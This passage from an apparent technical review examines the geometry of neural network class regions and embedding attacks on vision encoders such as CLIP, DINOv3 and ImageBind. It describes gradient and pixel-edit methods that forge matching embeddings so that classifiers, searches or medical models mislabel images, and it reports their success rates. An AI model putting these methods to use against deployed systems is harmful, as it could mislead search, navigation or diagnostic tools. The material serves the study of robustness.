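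1/estimate ≈ 1/(number of samples) + 1/(true value).

A million images of uniform noise at CIFAR-10's size should therefore score about 3,063, and Salvatore and colleagues report about 3,060 for their million samples. At ImageNet's size, a million noise images should score about 130,800, and the paper reports over 130,000. The variances are also close. Uniform noise has a variance of 1/12 ≈ 0.08 in every direction, and those of the standard CIFAR-10 networks' samples cluster around 0.1.

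If every search started from the same grey image, with no added randomness, all the searches would end at the same point. The samples would then have no spread, even though the region would be unchanged. The participation ratio therefore depends on the starting images and the distance the search has to cover, as well as on the region.

Some of the evidence still favours a high dimension. The same noise gives much lower values for robust networks, so starting from noise does not guarantee a high estimate. Salvatore and colleagues also started searches from natural photographs and found that the distances to the "truck" region correlated strongly with those from noise and were usually slightly shorter. However, this control compares distances, not participation ratios. Calculating the participation ratio for the unmodified noise and for samples that started from photographs would test the dimension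 estimate directly.

Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) provide independent support in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, using a different method. They started from a training photograph of another class, allowed it to change only within a random flat subspace of d dimensions, and looked for the smallest d at which a search reliably reached 50% probability for the target class. Two flat sets in a D-dimensional space generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least D, so they took the region's dimension to be D − d. For a standard ResNet on CIFAR-10, fewer than 72 dimensions were enough for every class, which puts each region's dimension above 3,000 out of a possible 3,072. Using starting images from different distributions had no effect on the result.

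A class region is not flat, so its dimension has to be interpreted differently. For general sets, Fort and colleagues use Gordon's theorem, which relates the chance that a search meets the set to how large the set appears from the starting image, averaged over all directions. A region has a high dimension in this sense if it is large or close by. The result therefore confirms that searches with little freedom to move can reach the region from nearly anywhere, but it is not a count of the directions inside the region.

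### From dimension to volume

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a network must confidently assign exponentially more images to a class than people would, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They write that a region with 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions "fills up nearly all of image space".

That cannot be true of every class. No image can have a probability above 0.9 for two classes, so the class regions do not overlap. On average, each of the ten CIFAR-10 regions occupies at most a tenth of the space, and each of the thousand ImageNet regions occupies at most a thousandth. Yet every class region of the standard CIFAR-10 network has a participation ratio of about 3,060.

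The participation ratio also does not depend on the region's size. A cube with sides 0.9 times as long as those of the full 3,072-dimensional image space has the maximum ratio, 3,072, but only 0.9³⁰⁷² ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁴¹ of the volume. A star with thin arms reaching towards images in all directions could have a high ratio and an even smaller volume.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*, measured volume more directly by estimating how many of all possible inputs give each output value. They studied networks with a single logit that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. For images of 5 by 5 black or white pixels, their estimate almost exactly matched a count of all 2²⁵ ≈ 34 million inputs. For full-sized digits, a small network with 97.8% test accuracy gave most inputs a logit of around −55. They estimated that inputs with logits between −20 and 12, the range for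 real digits, were rarer by factors whose natural logarithms are in the thousands.

Those factors need caution because the estimate reaches e⁵⁵⁰⁰ at a logit of 18, but only 256⁷⁸⁴ ≈ e⁴³⁴⁷ different images exist, so no logit value that occurs can be rarer than another by that much. Even so, the result suggests that one of the two classes can take up all but a minute fraction of the volume. Liu and colleagues also inspected hundreds of samples across the range of logits and recognised no digits, which supports part of the argument about misalignment.

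The human side of the comparison uses natural cat photographs, which are a small subset of all the images people would call a cat. Changing every pixel of a cat photograph by an invisible amount leaves it a picture of a cat, so the human region also extends in all D directions. The participation ratio of photographs doesn't reflect this because such changes add very little variance.

Larger changes can raise the ratio while leaving the object recognisable. For example, ImageNet photographs could be shrunk to 56 by 56 pixels and each placed in the middle of a 224 by 224 field of fresh random noise. If the photographs have a participation ratio of 20 and their pixel values a standard deviation of 0.25, the combined images have a ratio of about 8,300, and people could still name most of the objects. The figure of 20 therefore describes a collection of photographs, and the true contrast between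 networks and people is smaller than 130,000 to 20. The noise-like samples still show a large difference.

Even the figure for photographs is unsettled. Fort and colleagues reported a participation ratio of about 260 for CIFAR-10 classes, while the 2026 work reported about 10. Fort and colleagues also found that 98 directions hold 90% of the variance, which by the formula above limits the ratio to about 121. Their 260 must therefore come from a different calculation, and the figure of about 10 is more credible.

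### From dimension to nearness

Salvatore and colleagues propose that high dimension explains adversarial examples, because a region that extends in almost every direction must pass close to any image. They illustrate this with a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a D-dimensional space. Its expected squared distance from a random image is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term is the distance in the directions the ellipsoid lacks, and it shrinks as d grows. The second is the distance left in the directions it has, if it is too small to reach the image. In their simulation with D = 3,072, the total fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

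That simulation used radii between 6 and 30. With a radius of 1, a full-dimensional ball would be at a squared distance of (√512 − 1)² ≈ 468, only slightly closer than a single point at 512. A high-dimensional region is therefore close to everything only if it is also large. The researchers acknowledge that dimension alone does not determine distance.

They then tested the prediction on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of adversarial robustness. The more robust networks had lower participation ratios, and searches that started from noise had to travel further to reach their regions. The ratio averaged about 250 for the most robust networks. ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

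| Share of attacked images labelled correctly | Participation ratios of some class regions | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 3,060 | noise |
| 43% | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | noise |
| 60% | 289 (horse), 307 (dog) | recognisable |
| 71% | 80 (deer), 133 (dog), 140 (horse) | recognisable |

The correlation between dimension and distance is weaker evidence than it seems that lower dimension causes robustness, because both measurements come from the same searches. When a search ends near its starting point, the distance is short and the samples keep the high participation ratio of noise. When it ends farther away, it can replace the noise with patterns that many samples of the class share, which lowers the ratio. Robustness could therefore increase the distance and lower the measured dimension by making searches move farther, even if lower dimension doesn't cause robustness. A better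 test would be to train networks specifically to have lower-dimensional regions and then attack them.

In the earlier work, Fort and colleagues found the opposite trend. The networks with higher-dimensional regions were more robust to random noise and to corruptions such as blur. Networks with more training data or wider layers also tended to have higher-dimensional regions. Both trends may be real, but lower dimension does not always mean greater robustness. The networks in the earlier work had no adversarial training, and random corruptions are a much milder test than attacks.

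The low participation ratios of robust networks may also be consistent with the wide triangles of the adversarially trained ResNet-50, because the two measurements use different kinds of images. The corners of the triangles are a photograph and two images close to photographs, while the searches for the participation ratio begin in static. A region can be broad among photograph-like images and still be far from static. A search from static would then have to build visible structure before reaching the region, which would explain both the low ratio and the recognisable dogs and horses. Applying both measurements to the same networks would test this explanation.

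## Matched embeddings in general-purpose vision encoders

A general-purpose vision encoder such as CLIP turns an image into an embedding, and other programs decide what to do with the result. CLIP learned from images with captions, while a newer encoder, DINOv3, learned from images alone. Programs that use either encoder usually treat two inputs as close in meaning if their embeddings u and v have a high *cosine similarity*,

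cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖·‖v‖),

which is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

A program can search a photo collection with CLIP by embedding the query text and returning the photographs with the closest embeddings. It can classify a photograph by embedding a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a goldfinch", and picking the phrase whose embedding is closest to the photograph's. With DINOv3, it can compare the photograph's embedding with a *prototype* of each class, the average embedding of some known examples. Programs that filter images or remove duplicates also rely on how close embeddings are.

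If two images have exactly the same embedding, a program that receives only the embedding cannot distinguish them. *Malicious Path Manipulations via Exploitation of Representation Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language Navigation Systems* (2024) gives the example of a navigation system, which will treat any image as a stop sign if it shares a stop sign's representation. If the match is only approximate, the effect depends on the program.

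### Gradient descent on the embedding

Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, used gradient descent to match one image's embedding to a reference image's by minimizing half the squared distance between them, much as Sabour and colleagues had done for hidden layers. They set no limit on the size of the changes to the image, but the changes stayed too small to notice. Their main encoder was ImageBind, which builds on CLIP and outputs 1,024 numbers. The search took about 3,000 steps at a high learning rate and 25,000 at a low one. It worked on every image they tried, and also when it started from random noise. When they used ImageBind as a classifier, it labelled the altered cat photographs as a dog, a tiger, a racing car, a panda or a zebra, depending on the reference. *Unaligning Everything* (2024) extends the method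 to matching an image with a chosen text.

Salman and colleagues conclude that the input space contains large, piecewise linear regions in which very different images share an embedding. Counting dimensions shows that near any photograph, at least 149,504 independent directions should leave the embedding unchanged. But the matched photographs are weak evidence that these directions lead to other classes, because the search that produced them moved in different directions. Along the search path, the embedding changed about a hundred times as fast as in random directions, and about ten thousand times as fast as in the directions that should leave it unchanged. The search therefore exploited the encoder's oversensitivity, as it does with ordinary classifiers.

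*Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?*, by the same group, applies the method to medical images and clips any pixel change larger than a set limit after each step. Each retina photograph has 384 × 384 × 3 = 442,368 values, and its embedding has 384. In the table, "success" means that the classifier gave the altered image the reference image's true label. The pixel change is the root-mean-square difference, in brightness levels out of 255, that corresponds to the study's average image-quality score.

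| Images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success | Mean cosine to reference | Pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinas, five grades of diabetic damage | 81.3% | 5–6% | 74–76% | 0.84 | 1.9 |
| Retinas, normal or diseased | 87.2% | 26–27% | 73–74% | 0.77 | 1.7 |
| Blood cells | 91.1% | 17.8% | 85.5% | 0.93 | 0.4 |
| Skin lesions | 74.3% | 51.5% | 73.5% | 0.87 | 0.6 |

For the retinas, a pixel limit five times as large made almost no difference. The figures for skin lesions need caution because the two percentages add up to 125%, and an altered image cannot get both its own correct label and the reference's label if the two differ. Some of these pairs probably showed the same condition, in which case the fall in accuracy understates the effect on pairs that showed different conditions.

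The study describes the matched representations as "nearly identical" and attributes the failures to the classifier. An exact match would give every altered image the label that the classifier gives its reference, so the success rate would equal the classifier's accuracy on the references. If the references are typical test images, that is about 81% for the first set and 87% for the second. The classifier's own errors can then explain about three-quarters of the failures in the first set but only half of those in the second. The rest must come from the remaining difference between the embeddings. That difference is substantial. For embeddings scaled to length 1,

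‖u − v‖ = √(2 − 2·cos(u, v)),

so a cosine of 0.77 leaves a distance of 0.68, almost half of the 1.41 between embeddings at right angles.

### Coloured dots on a blank canvas

In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) moved embeddings towards a target without using gradients. Their search starts from a white canvas of 224 by 224 pixels. Each try replaces one *pixel-channel* (the red, green or blue value of a single pixel) with a random value. The search keeps the change only if it raises the cosine similarity to the target, and never edits the same pixel-channel again. After 50,000 tries, the result is a white picture with a few hundred coloured dots.

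The researchers tested DINOv3 and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. For OpenCLIP, each target was a text embedding, either of a phrase naming an ImageNet class or averaged over five captions for a photograph from the Flickr30k collection. For DINOv3, each target was the average embedding of 50 photographs of a class. They then ranked all 1,000 targets by their similarity to the edited canvas.

| | OpenCLIP, class phrases | OpenCLIP, captions | DINOv3, class prototypes |
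|---|---|---|---|
| Intended target ranked first | 94.1% | 87.6% | 85.8% |
| Intended target in the top five | 98.5% | 95.8% | 94.9% |
| Pixel-channels changed | 0.29% | 0.28% | 0.61% |
| Mean cosine, white canvas | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| Mean cosine, edited canvas | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Mean cosine, natural images | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.58 |

The dots have to be in the right places. With the same number of random edits, the intended target came first 0.1% of the time, the rate expected by chance. In DINOv3, the success rate fell as the encoder got larger, from 96.5% for the smallest of three versions to 72.5% for the largest.

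The starting canvas mattered even more. For class phrases in OpenCLIP, success fell from 94.1% on white to 35.3% on black and 0.1% on random noise. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a dense random background overwhelms the few edits. Gradient searches by Salman and colleagues and by Salvatore and colleagues succeeded from noise, so this failure doesn't show that noise is far from an image with the right embedding. On the noise canvas, the one-value-at-a-time search kept only about 45 of the 50,000 changes it tried. If the encoder responds smoothly, about half of all tiny changes should raise the similarity at first, so part of the failure may come from limited numerical precision or from how the search handles the changes it tries.

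The edited canvases barely work on other encoders, even closely related ones. The two OpenCLIP versions below divide images into patches of different sizes.

| Made for | Tested on | Ranked first | Median rank out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, 16-pixel patches | the same encoder | 93.9% | 1 |
| OpenCLIP, 16-pixel patches | OpenCLIP, 32-pixel patches | 1.1% | 176 |
| OpenCLIP, 32-pixel patches | OpenCLIP, 16-pixel patches | 0.4% | 321 |
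| OpenCLIP, 16-pixel patches | DINOv3 | 0.6% | 386 |
| DINOv3 | OpenCLIP, 16-pixel patches | 0.2% | 449 |

A canvas with no information about the target would have a median rank of about 500, so a little information does carry over between the two OpenCLIP versions. Small changes to the picture also remove most of the effect. In a test with 64 targets per encoder, ordinary JPEG compression reduced the first-place rate from 93.8% to 14.1% for class phrases in OpenCLIP, and from 82.8% to zero for DINOv3. A search engine that compresses or crops every upload would therefore stop most of these canvases, unless the attacker accounted for that step.

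### First place is not a match

To rank first, the intended target only has to be closer to the edited canvas than the other 999 are. At a cosine of 0.33, the canvas is still about 71° from its target, and at 0.54 it is about 57° away. Cosines this low are normal in OpenCLIP, even for photographs, though the searches by Salvatore and colleagues reached at least 0.6 in CLIP.

Two images can also be equally close to a target without being close to each other. In DINOv3, the edited canvas has a mean cosine of 0.54 with the class prototype, compared with 0.58 for a natural image. If the remaining parts of their embeddings are unrelated, the cosine between the two images is only 0.54 × 0.58 ≈ 0.31. Depending on how those parts relate, it could range from about −0.4 to almost 1. The canvas's embedding therefore resembles the class average but may not match that of any image in the class.

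Matching a single image was harder. When Gupta and colleagues used image embeddings as targets in OpenCLIP, the intended target ranked first in 27.8% of cases on ImageNet and 41.2% on Flickr30k. The mean cosine similarities were 0.62 and 0.53, respectively. These were higher than for text targets, but a plain white canvas already scored 0.31 and 0.23.

The direction of the ranking also matters, because the experiment ranks targets for a fixed image, as a classifier does, whereas a search engine ranks images for a fixed query. The mean cosines suggest that the canvases would often outrank an average photograph of the class in an OpenCLIP search, but to appear first they would have to outrank every photograph in the collection.

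A white picture with coloured dots has no true class that could differ from the target's, so it belongs in the "garbage class", like the noisy metamers.

### Photographs that are close without any search

Pairs of ordinary photographs avoid both problems, since each shows something recognisable and nobody has tuned the pixels to the encoder. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched ImageNet and another large collection for *CLIP-blind pairs*, which have a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. For 150 of these pairs, they wrote questions about the visible difference, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of the 300 questions correctly.

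Other papers have used different similarity thresholds. *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) required a similarity of at least 0.9 in CLIP and at most 0.55 in DINOv2. *Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No* (2024) used pairs with similarities between 0.96 and 0.99, excluding closer pairs so that the differences would be easy to see.

The two photographs in such a pair may well belong to the same ImageNet class, because the direction a dog faces doesn't change its class. They are invariance-based adversarial examples only if the correct answer depends on the detail that differs between them.

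Tong and colleagues also tested whether CLIP-type encoders could match each photograph in a pair to the right one of two captions. They used 15 pairs for each of nine kinds of difference. The original CLIP got both photographs right in 19.3% of pairs, and the best of ten encoders did so in 39.3%. Guessing separately for each photograph would give 25%. Left-right direction and similar differences were among the hardest, with no encoder above 26.7%. The researchers had selected pairs that CLIP represents similarly, so the low scores don't measure how common such pairs are.

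### How much of the difference survives

Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *On Erroneous Agreements of CLIP Image Embeddings*, questioned whether a high cosine similarity means that information is missing. They give the example of the vectors (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10), which have a cosine similarity of 0.989 but are easy to tell apart, since subtracting the third number from the first gives −2 for one and 2 for the other.

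CLIP can still tell two images apart by comparing them with captions when their embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.99. Scaled to unit length, the embeddings are 0.14 apart, so their similarities to the same caption can differ by up to 0.14. In OpenCLIP, that is more than the 0.09 difference between a white canvas and a photograph of the right class. How close a match 0.99 is also depends on the encoder. CLIP's training compares images with text but never with other images, and *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) examines the argument that this makes its image-to-image similarities unreliable.

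Li, Koh and Du tested the idea on pairs of photographs showing the same two objects in different positions, such as a dog to the left or right of a table. The CLIP embeddings of each pair had an average cosine similarity above 0.99. CLIP chose the right caption for 49.0% of the photographs, but for both photographs in only 1.9% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The score for pairs was so low because CLIP usually chose the same caption for both photographs, which made exactly one answer right. The two percentages imply that this happened in about 94% of pairs.

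LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, got 98.1% of the same pairs right, although it uses the same image encoder as CLIP with unchanged weights. LLaVA reads the encoder's outputs for all the patches of an image, while CLIP compares a single summary embedding with the caption. LLaVA's result therefore shows that the encoder still had the dog's position before producing the summary, but not that the summary contains it.

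Li, Koh and Du retrained LLaVA to produce one embedding per image. This embedding gave the right captions for 95.1% of left-right pairs when the prompt included the question, but for none when the prompt asked only for a representation of the image. One embedding can therefore hold the dog's position, but an encoder that isn't given the question may not make that information prominent.

The CLIP-blind pairs were harder, and LLaVA answered both questions correctly for 25.3% of them, no better than guessing. But when the researchers compared a model's slightly different outputs for the two photographs, accuracy rose to 14.0 percentage points above chance for CLIP and 23.3 for LLaVA. CLIP's outputs here depend only on the summary embedding, so that embedding retains at least some of the difference between the photographs. These pairs are good evidence that CLIP gives some visible details very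 little weight even without an attack, but not that it discards them entirely.

### Newer models

Further training of CLIP has brought modest gains. In *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained its image encoder to preserve the relations between images that DINOv2 represents. On the caption version of the test, their large model got 24.2% of pairs right, compared with 19.0% for an earlier method. This is a gain of about seven pairs out of 135, and the result is still no better than guessing. Replacing LLaVA's encoder with the new one made no overall difference on eight other benchmarks. Wang and colleagues note that methods using image generators as teachers have achieved larger gains.

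Models that answer questions have improved much more. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists GPT-5 at 86.33% on the questions about CLIP-blind pairs. This probably means GPT-5 answered 259 of the 300 individual questions correctly, since no whole number of the 150 pairs gives that percentage. If so, it got both questions right for between 73% and 86% of pairs. The pairs were chosen using CLIP's embeddings, so a model with a different encoder may never have had trouble telling them apart.

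Other simple visual tasks remain difficult. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 90.0 on basic recognition and 79.7 on mirror images, but only 27.5 on counting. These tasks do not use pairs with nearly equal embeddings, so the errors could come from either the image encoder or the language model that processes its output.
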